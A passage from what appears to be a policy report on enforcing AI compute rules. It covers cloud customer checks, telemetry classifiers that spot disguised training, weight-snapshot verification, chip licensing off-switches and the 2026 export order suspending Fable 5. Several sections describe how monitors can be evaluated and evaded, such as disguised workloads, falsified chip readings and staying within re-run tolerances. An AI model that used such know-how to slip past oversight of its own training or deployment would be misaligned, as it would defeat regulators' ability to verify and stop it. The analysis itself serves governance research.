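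According to IANS's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bureau would have 120 days after the bill became law to open a secure website for tips, and fines would pay for a fund for the programme. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also approved the bill. The full House had not yet voted on it by 11 June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), a law firm's article in favour of the bill.

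The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a good precedent for paying informants. Since 2011, it has paid people who report financial fraud between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. This approach seems well suited to chip smuggling, because drivers, warehouse staff and accountants may all see evidence that satellite images would not show, such as new labels on a crate of servers.

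But fines may not provide money for rewards when the smuggler is a front company with no assets in the US. Rewards also attract false or malicious tips, which take time to investigate. And an informant in an authoritarian country may risk prison by contacting an American agency, whatever the reward.

The act also covers only export violations. An engineer who learned that her employer was secretly training a model in Virginia on legally purchased chips would have nothing to report under it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but doesn't pay them. A cap on training would need its own reward programme. Each government would also have to let its citizens report to foreign inspectors as well as to its own officials, because those officials might be running a secret project themselves.

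## Checking what the chips are used for

Once officials have found a data centre, they still have to determine whether it is training a model that the rule covers. They can't do this by touring the building, because the same chips can do many kinds of work.

An authority could check what the chips are used for in four ways. The last column of the table is based on Ansari's April 2026 ratings, which are one researcher's judgement from published work.

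| Method | What it measures | Who has to cooperate | What stays confidential | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | who rented which chips, and for how long | the cloud provider | code, data and weights | records usable now; customer checks soon |
| Readings from chips and power meters | power, memory use, data traffic | whoever runs the chips | code, data and weights | usable now if nobody is cheating |
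| Saved snapshots and partial re-running | whether the declared training produces the saved weights | the developer and the chip maker | nearly everything, if the re-running happens on a sealed cluster | needs research |
| People on site | records, equipment, what staff say | the developer | whatever the visitors agree not to reveal | basic inspections usable now |

### What a cloud provider knows

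*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using cloud providers' billing records to enforce AI rules, much as governments rely on banks to spot money laundering. Providers would identify their large customers, record their usage, and check that their work matched what they had declared.

Providers already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, but a customer can fake much of this. Banks investigate risky customers more closely, sometimes commissioning intelligence reports to find out who ultimately owns a company. Doing this for everyone who rents a chip would be slow and intrusive. But few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so a provider could investigate only those few, without investigating students and small firms.

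Usage records are much harder to fake, because the provider makes them itself. They set an upper limit on what the customer can have computed:

**most possible compute (FLOP) = chips × seconds × top speed of each chip**

If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, the limit is 10⁴ × (5.2 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵, or about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it can't have reached 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips. It may have trained a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or it may have trained several smaller models or run a chatbot. The provider would have to ask which, then check the answer against how the chips behaved.

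A customer can also split its work between providers so that none of them sees the whole. Heim and colleagues compare this to the way criminals break up a bank deposit to stay below the reporting limit. They recommend standard records so that a customer's use can be added up across providers. Ansari thinks customer checks are technically simple for a single provider and that coordination between providers is the hard part.

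None of this requires the provider to read a customer's code or data. Usage records can still reveal trade secrets, because a rival who learned that a company had booked 30,000 chips for three months could guess its plans. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers give regulators general usage figures on request and keep the details confidential unless an investigation needs them.

### What American rules ask of cloud companies

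Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, called for American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model.

The export rule of 19 November 2026 brought back customer checks. It requires a licence to supply data centres that rent more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing to companies from certain countries. There are 22 of these countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). National Law Review reports that a chip supplier is expected to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

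A supplier can't protect itself by not asking questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that being aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it. Anyone already renting out more computing power than the limit has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to get a licence.

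The rule depends mainly on who the customer is. What the chips are used for also matters to some extent, since the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products to shoppers, and covers renting chips to train models for companies from the listed countries. But it doesn't require an American company that rents 32,000 chips to tell anyone what it is training.

The rule may also lack firm support. The Commerce Department bureau that has to enforce it said in its announcement that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle the bureau's authority over rented computing, by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate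 hadn't passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

Cloud rules work best for developers that rent their chips, but Google and Meta own theirs. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply whether a company supplies computing to customers or to its own researchers. This would close the legal gap, but the company would be reporting on itself, so an authority would want evidence from another source.

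### Telling training from other work

Chips' power use, memory use and data traffic can provide evidence of whether they are being used for training or inference. All three tend to follow different patterns because training takes about three times as much computing per token and requires the chips to keep exchanging corrections to the model.

Earlier research had shown that software could recognise these patterns when nobody was hiding anything. Heim and colleagues cite programs that sorted AI work by type of model with 95% accuracy. They caution that researchers had mostly generated the data themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

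In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested such software against people trying to fool it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, did so two months later. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, and recorded them once a second. Across nine types of chip, they made 1,404 recordings:

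- 867 of training, of which 421 were disguised as something else
- 352 of inference
- 185 of other work, such as scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining

They then built a classifier, a program that learned from these examples to label a 30-second stretch of readings as training or not. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises, tested the classifier against them, and retrained it on the ones it had missed.

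| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All types of work, on recordings held back from its training | 98.2% correct; missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work |
| Undisguised work, on familiar types of chip | 100% correct |
| Disguises it hadn't seen before, on average | 92.2% caught |
| Unfamiliar disguises spread over several chips | at least 99.6% caught |
| Unfamiliar disguises by someone with a copy of an earlier classifier | 43% to 87% caught |

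The last row shows the main weakness. The classifier caught all of those disguises after it was retrained on them, but a regulator would have to keep the software secret and keep updating it. Rahman and Tajdari think defenders have the advantage because training always takes extra energy, so a developer who hides the training well has to train more slowly or waste computing on other work. That seems right for a frontier run, where the waste is expensive, but less so for a small one.

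False alarms could cause more trouble than missed cases. If customers declared 1,000 jobs as inference and ten were really training, a classifier with the error rates in the first row would flag all or nearly all of the ten, plus about 30 jobs that really were inference. About three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. A regulator could wait until a job has been flagged repeatedly before acting, or use a setting that produces fewer false alarms but misses more training. Either way, a flag is better used as a reason to ask questions than as proof of a violation.

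The experiments were also tiny compared with frontier training, using at most eight chips at once. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be at least as distinctive, because the chips have to communicate so much, but they haven't tested this. They used only Nvidia chips and didn't test disguises that rewrite the chip's lowest-level software.

The method also depends on readings that haven't been falsified. A cloud provider can usually rely on its readings because its customers don't control the underlying machines. A developer that owns its chips controls all the software and could send the regulator false numbers. To prevent this, the chip would have to prevent its owner from altering the readings and sign them before they leave the chip.

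A separate power meter makes it harder to lie about what chips are used for. Rahman and Tajdari attached one to a desktop computer and found that some ways of disguising the graphics chip's work made the computer's main processor work much harder, which the graphics chip's own readings didn't show. At a data centre, an inspector could compare the chips' own readings with those from a meter on the building's electricity supply, like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated.

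Collecting the nine readings doesn't noticeably slow the chips, whereas an alternative method that examines the work in more detail takes 13 to 54 times as long. The readings also reveal nothing about the content of the code or data, so developers have less reason to object.

A classifier's label is not enough to determine whether a rule applies. "Training" includes student projects and small adjustments to existing models, so a regulator would have to combine the label with a count of chip-hours. Reinforcement learning makes the label less clear, because the model generates many answers, which is inference, between updates to its parameters. Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as they converge.

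### Checking a declared training run

Suppose a developer admits that it trained a model but understates the compute or lies about the data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check, named after a language model from 2022:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the snapshot changes.
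2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints of the whole model.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, checks them for tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript of the training that led to that snapshot.
5. The inspector re-runs a few stretches of the training, each from one checkpoint to the next, and sees whether the result matches.

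Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. Imagine a developer with 100,000 chips that declares only small training runs, though 1,000 of the chips took part in a forbidden one. Each chip the inspector picks has a 1% chance of being among them. If every chip involved holds an incriminating snapshot, the chance of finding at least one among *n* chips is

**1 − 0.99ⁿ**

which reaches 90% at about 230 chips. If 32,000 of the chips took part, six would be enough. A larger violation is therefore easier to catch.

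The same arithmetic applies to the transcript. Suppose the transcript divides the training into 1,000 stretches, and the developer has lied about the data in 50 of them. When the inspector re-runs one of those 50 with the declared data, the weights come out different. Re-running 45 stretches chosen at random gives a 90% chance of including at least one false stretch, and takes 4.5% of the computation used in the original training. Checking a run of 10²⁶ FLOP this way would still occupy about 1,450 H100s for ninety days and cost around $6 million in rent. A developer might accept that once, but would object to paying for it with every experiment.

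Shavit also estimated the staff needed to find a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many AI chips as Shavit assumed, though many are slower. The estimate also allows for some delay in detection, because a snapshot from early in a run doesn't show that the run later went over the limit. It applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, unless the authority sets its alarm threshold lower.

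To protect trade secrets, the developer would at first hand over only hashes of its transcript. The re-running would happen on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides had agreed on and that had no outside connection. The inspector would learn whether the transcript passed, without seeing the data or weights. A company and its own government could probably agree on such a cluster, but the US and China would each worry that the other had tampered with it, and Shavit concedes that maintaining one may be quite hard.

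The mathematics of sampling is sound, but nobody has yet shown that developers can't fool the re-running test. Two honest runs of the same training give slightly different results because of small hardware effects, so the inspector has to accept a near match, and a cheating developer can try to stay within that margin. Researchers have defeated early versions of the test. One remedy is to make the developer commit to its data before training starts, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. This doesn't suit reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during training.

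AI chips are also used for work unrelated to AI, and Shavit found no reliable way for the snapshot software to distinguish it from AI work. Some chips would therefore need exemptions, which a developer could abuse. In 2026, Ansari still rated the whole approach as needing research and development.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who sits with the staff can learn things that no meter records, by asking what a training run is for, reading its plan, and noticing projects that nobody has mentioned to the regulator. Ansari rates ordinary data centre inspections as usable now because they need no new technology. But they take a lot of labour and show only what is happening during the visit.

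SB 315, an Illinois law, will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Auditors can compare what a company told the authorities with its internal records, such as chip bookings, test results and messages between engineers. Audits usually cover past activity, so they may not find an undeclared training run until months after the weights exist. That delay is acceptable for enforcing a register or a duty to report, but it is too late to enforce a cap.

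Embedded evaluators could discover an undeclared run sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, the news agency ANI reported. Both promises are voluntary, and their value depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see. An evaluator who can see every job on the company's chips could notice an undeclared run in its first week, but one who sees only the finished models the company chooses to share would learn little more than an outside tester.

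An evaluator also can't enforce the rules if the company can forbid it to speak to the authorities or end the arrangement after an awkward question. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. A law could give evaluators a right of access, a duty to report violations and an employer other than the company they evaluate.

Developers reasonably object that evaluators could expose their secrets. Evaluators who understand frontier training well enough to judge it could also work for a competitor, and they would take what they had learned with them. Companies can limit this risk by letting evaluators read sensitive files only on site, checking their backgrounds and temporarily barring them from joining a rival. But restricting what evaluators see also makes their approval less reliable.

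Evaluators also see mostly data from the company's own computers. Ansari cites a scale of AI audits whose highest level includes surprise inspections, taking sample chips apart and monitoring designed to catch active deception. The researchers who devised the scale say this level isn't yet feasible. For now, an evaluator could do a simpler version by comparing the company's list of jobs with the electricity bill and the number of chips in the building. If the list implies that half the chips are idle but the building is using full power, the evaluator has reason to ask why.

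### What has to wait for new chips

The methods that work now all rely on someone in the building being honest. This is tolerable for domestic rules, because a company that lies risks prosecution and has employees who may talk. It is a much bigger problem for a treaty, because the government may be lying too. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based methods and found that most of those a treaty would need are the least developed.

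Chips that counted their own operations would help most with enforcing a compute threshold. The H100 already has counters for this, which engineers use to find faults. An authority could use them where the operator cooperates, but they weren't designed to prevent tampering by the owner. A stronger design would seal the AI chip in a case with a second processor, which would check all the data going in and out and erase its secret keys if anyone opened the case. Its designers are confident that some version would work, though they accept that early ones may be less secure. Nobody has published measurements of how much it would slow the chip.

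In principle, developers could also use the chips themselves to prove that they had stayed under a compute limit or carried out a safety test, without revealing the model. The H100 has a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about the software it ran. But Ansari reports that the existing version worked for only one chip at a time, so it can't be used for frontier training until Nvidia extends it to whole clusters.

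Owners have unlimited time alone with their chips, so no design will be impossible to break. Ansari argues that a design doesn't have to be unbreakable. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will probably look for flaws in the software, and chip makers know how to fix many of those. A government could cut chips open and alter them, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive and would leave marks for inspectors to find. A flaw that someone plants at the factory is a greater danger because it would affect every chip.

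Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such functions, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If work started in January 2027, monitored chips would be common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari roughly guesses that the few countries that now dominate chip-making could lose the power to impose such designs between about 2032 and 2036.

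## Stopping a training run or a model

If an evaluator discovers on day 60 of a 90-day training run that a developer is training a forbidden model on 32,000 H100s, the authority has 30 days before the weights are finished. It could ask several people to stop the run, or to stop customers from using the model afterwards, but some of them would act too late and others would also stop much harmless work.

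| Means | Who acts | How fast | What else stops | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the company | an agency or court | hours, if the company obeys | nothing, if the order names one run | developers who are abroad, hidden or defiant |
| Withdrawal of cloud service | the cloud provider | minutes to hours | the customer's other work with that provider | chips the developer owns, and foreign providers |
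| Power cut | the electricity company | at once, unless the site has generators | everything in the building | sites that generate their own power |
| Refusal of new chips | chip makers and export officials | months | other projects waiting for the chips | chips already delivered |
| Chips that need a renewable licence | whoever holds the signing key | days or weeks | all work on those chips | chips without the function |
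| Closure of hosted access | the developer | hours | customers' products that use the model | training, and weights that other people hold |

### Orders, cloud accounts and power

An order can stop a single training run without affecting the rest of the company. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed that a developer can halt a large run quickly. But a developer stopped on day 60 still has the run's checkpoints. The latest is a model with two-thirds of its planned training, or about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this example, and it may already be more capable than the rule allows. The order therefore has to cover the checkpoints too, for instance by requiring the company to seal them under an inspector's supervision.

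If the developer ignores the order and rents its chips, the cloud provider can suspend its account. Ansari rates this method as usable now because providers already suspend customers who break their terms. A provider can also refuse to run a finished model that lacks a licence. The developer may move to a provider in another country, but it would first have to find another 32,000 chips and get its latest checkpoint out.

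Cutting the power shuts down any data centre that depends on the grid, whoever owns the chips. The shutdown may not be immediate, because many sites have backup generators, and the authority would also have to stop fuel deliveries to them.

Refusing to sell the developer more chips would not stop this run, because the developer already has the chips it needs. Governments can block sales very quickly, however. The US imposed its April 2025 licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip in a private letter, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to National Law Review. Chinese companies kept the H20s they already had.

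### Chips that need a renewable licence

All these methods require the authority to know where the chips are. Offline licensing is a proposal for stopping chips the authority can't find. Each chip would work only until its licence ran out, and would then need a new one. It is called "offline" because the owner can fetch the licence on another computer and load it by hand, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

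Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identification number, along with anything else the regulator asks for, such as the chip's location and purpose.
2. The regulator sends back a small file with the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (a clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock). The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
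3. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored in its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It also checks that the licence is for this chip and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip permanently records the licence number, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. The chip subtracts cycles as it works. When none are left, it halts and looks for another licence.

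Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last just under a week. If the regulator refused to renew on day 60, the run would stop by about day 67. But an owner who had saved up five licences could finish the run. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licences only after the chip provides signed proof that it has used its old ones.

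*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains why an AI chip should stop by default. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location. If the chip needs regular permission to keep running, the regulator can stop it by withholding that permission.

Other versions differ in what they count and what happens when the allowance runs out. Al Ramiah and colleagues would count FLOP instead of clock cycles, so a large training run would need new approval partway through. Under the scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip without a licence would either shut down or run at reduced capacity. Ansari describes a 2024 design from the research organisation RAND in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the last thirty days of the example run would take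 more than eight years.

Parts of this technology exist. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already checks that its firmware is genuine and blocks rollbacks to older versions. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock later, which Ansari says is similar to RAND's design. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a rough firmware version in three months and a sturdier one in six. But Ansari judges that hardware off-switches still need research and development, and cites a review that found no working prototypes of on-chip controls.

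A firmware version could reach chips already sold, but only if their owners install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, which would have no effect on a smuggler. The firmware is also a single point of failure. If one official release had a flaw, an owner who never updated past it could exploit the flaw indefinitely.

Petrie's 2025 design avoids this by putting thousands of small security circuits throughout the chip. Each one checks its own licence and controls a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The main design stores no secret key on the chip for an attacker to extract.

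Petrie designed the circuits mainly to withstand a secret, billion-dollar project by a non-governmental group. Resisting a government that can take chips apart is a more ambitious goal. The circuits would also have to be built into new chips, so most chips in use wouldn't have them for years.

A weaker option is to let chips work freely but stop their owners from joining too many together. Ansari describes a proposal to limit communication outside an approved group of chips to one gigabyte a second, a fiftieth of the speed of the links Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. No existing chips have such a limit, and training methods that need less communication are making it less useful.

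### The order against Fable 5

The clearest test so far of a government's power to close hosted access came in June 2026.

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), Anthropic had given the government a preview and worked with it to reduce the risks. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reports that the administration had tried and failed to prevent the release.

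Anthropic and the government were already in dispute over the company's request that the Pentagon not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon announced it was designating the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

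Shortly after the June release, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day later, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer the two models. This included giving access to any foreign person anywhere, even an Anthropic employee.

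Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Americans lost access too, although the order didn't apply to them. Anthropic's other models stayed online. The law firm HSF Kramer says the US had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

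The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later reported that less capable models could find the same software flaws. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter.

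A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council. This complaint about Anthropic's conduct could be fair even if the flaw was minor. Outsiders can't judge because the government gave no official explanation. Duncan (2026) reported on 18 June that House members of both parties had written to ask for one.

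On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

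### What the order couldn't reach

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the shutdown late that Friday, so less than seven hours passed between the letter and the announcement. The shutdown worked because users reached the models through servers that Anthropic controlled or rented, and because Anthropic is an American company that chose to obey. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost access too.

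The order didn't stop anyone from developing AI. Anthropic still had the weights, and no account of the letter mentions a ban on training. The restriction on foreign employees might have slowed the company's research if it had lasted, but American staff could carry on. A developer that trains a model only for its own use would have lost even less, because it has no outside customers.

An order like this also can't recall an open-weight model. In mid-June, while Fable was offline, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them. A government could order websites to remove the file and punish companies that host it, but copies already downloaded would still work, and their holders could retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

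This limits how much time a shutdown can gain. US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 roughly equal to an American model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review. In May, they had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. If the gap stays at six to eight months, closing access to the best American model keeps its abilities from the public for about that long. The gap may be smaller in some fields. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard in July, although the leaderboard doesn't test skill at cyberattacks.

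Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI. The US had already conceded much of this for published weights, since its January 2025 rule on exporting model weights covered only closed models (*The Open-Weight Paradox*). Officials announced in May 2025 that they wouldn't enforce the rule, but as of July 2026 they had not formally repealed it, so they could revive the controls on closed weights without writing a new rule.

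Chips with renewable licences could help limit the use of an open-weight model, because a large model still needs AI chips to run. But the simple designs measure how much work a chip does and can't identify what the work is. To stop people from running one dangerous model, the regulator would have to shut down whole servers, including everything else running on them.

Even a closed model can reach people the government wants to exclude. A second Atlantic Council commentary cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military, but US export law didn't stop the sales. The commentary compares this to the spyware trade, in which companies set up subsidiaries abroad to escape one country's controls. It recommends finding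 out who ultimately owns each customer and reseller, and tracking executives who reappear at new companies.

Ownership checks don't help when customers lie about who they are. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude and train a rival model on the answers. That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach honestly, so Anthropic would have to notice what the accounts had in common. Closing them would stop further copying, but Alibaba would keep any answers it had already collected.

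### What could go wrong with a stronger switch

Governments might use a switch for the wrong reasons. On 27 August, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's First and Fifth Amendment rights in one of its two supply-chain designations, though an appeals court upheld the other on 25 September. Neither ruling was about the June order, and nobody has shown that the order was retaliation. But Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity played a part, and a government that publishes no evidence can do little to answer that suspicion.

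The order came in an unpublished letter, and its terms never appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government normally publishes its rules. Other developers therefore can't tell what flaw, or what behaviour after someone finds one, would bring the same response. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the government's pre-release reviews are if export controls can follow them. The Atlantic Council's first commentary warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can be used against them.

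Losing customers abroad would be expensive for developers. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the US could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the shutdown renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American technology.

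A licence built into chips would put far more power in one place, because whoever held the signing key could shut down hospitals, banks and laboratories in another country by not answering licence requests. Ansari expects many governments to find this unacceptable and considers remote disabling technically plausible but speculative for political reasons.

Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence. If there are *n* regulators and *k* of them must sign, then

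**keys a thief must steal = *k***

**regulators who can block a renewal = *n* − *k* + 1**

With nine regulators and a two-thirds rule, a thief would need six keys, and any four regulators together could shut down the chips. If all nine had to sign, a thief would need all nine keys, but any one regulator could shut down everybody's chips. So the rule that best protects against theft also makes it easiest for one government to misuse the switch. Ansari says nobody has designed a shared arrangement in detail.

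Accidents could do as much damage as abuse. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places and using different keys for different batches of chips. A broken connection to the regulator could also stop chips, so he suggests licences that last for days and a second way to deliver them, such as a satellite link. Longer licences give engineers more time to repair a fault, but a forbidden training run could also continue for that extra time.

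### Legal limits in the US

The government may not have had the power to issue the Fable order. Export law covers sending software abroad and some transfers of technology to foreigners inside the US. But Rasser, citing a Harvard Law Review analysis, notes that the software doesn't leave the country when a foreigner queries a model on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. The government lifted the controls a week later. Congress could settle the question for future cases with a law covering remote access.

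The constitutional questions would remain. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech. One argument that they are starts from Junger v. Daley (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The counterargument is that people read source code, but nobody can read ideas from billions of numerical weights, so weights are closer to a machine that produces text than to a text.

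Whether a court sees a rule as restricting speech or conduct matters most for open-weight models, because uploading a file for anyone to download resembles publishing. A court would probably find it easier to treat a limit on chips or electricity as a rule about conduct.

Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. One precedent is Freedman v. Maryland (1965), in which the Supreme Court said that a state that required approval for films had to decide quickly, go to court promptly if it wanted to forbid one, and prove its case there. A similar rule for weights would prevent an agency from blocking a model indefinitely by not deciding.

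It is also unsettled whether the government can force companies to put controls in chips. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, describe how the FBI tried in 2016 to make Apple help it unlock a dead suspect's iPhone, but found another way in before a court could decide whether the government can compel such help. They expect some companies to resist mandatory chip firmware too, and recommend collecting as little information as possible. Offline licensing requires fairly little, since the chip itself needs to reveal only its number and how much of its allowance it has used.

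### Proposed safeguards

The Atlantic Council's first commentary proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends public access to a model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after thirty days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The government would also publish its criteria, including how serious a flaw has to be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the Commerce Department, would judge the danger, and the department's export bureau could act only on the centre's written finding.

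The thirty-day limit would have made no difference in the Fable case, because the controls lasted only 18 days. A written finding would have mattered more, because the government would have had to explain why Fable was more dangerous than other models that could do the same things, and the company could have responded to that explanation.

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers proportionate to the problem. In June, such an agency might have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique within a few days and left the rest of the model online. This would have roughly matched the eventual settlement, without the shutdown. Rasser expects critics to say that the industry would capture the agency or that politicians would misuse it. He answers that the June process was already open to both dangers, because officials acted on one technology company's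 unverified claims about another.

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is set out in law and is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A developer has reasons to prefer a process that gives it notice and a chance to argue, but a notice period could be dangerous in an emergency. If someone had found a way to make a public model attack power grids, others could use the method during the notice period. A sensible law would let the government act first in such cases and require it to justify the order within days. The law would also need separate powers for training runs, because all of these proposals are mainly about models already in use.
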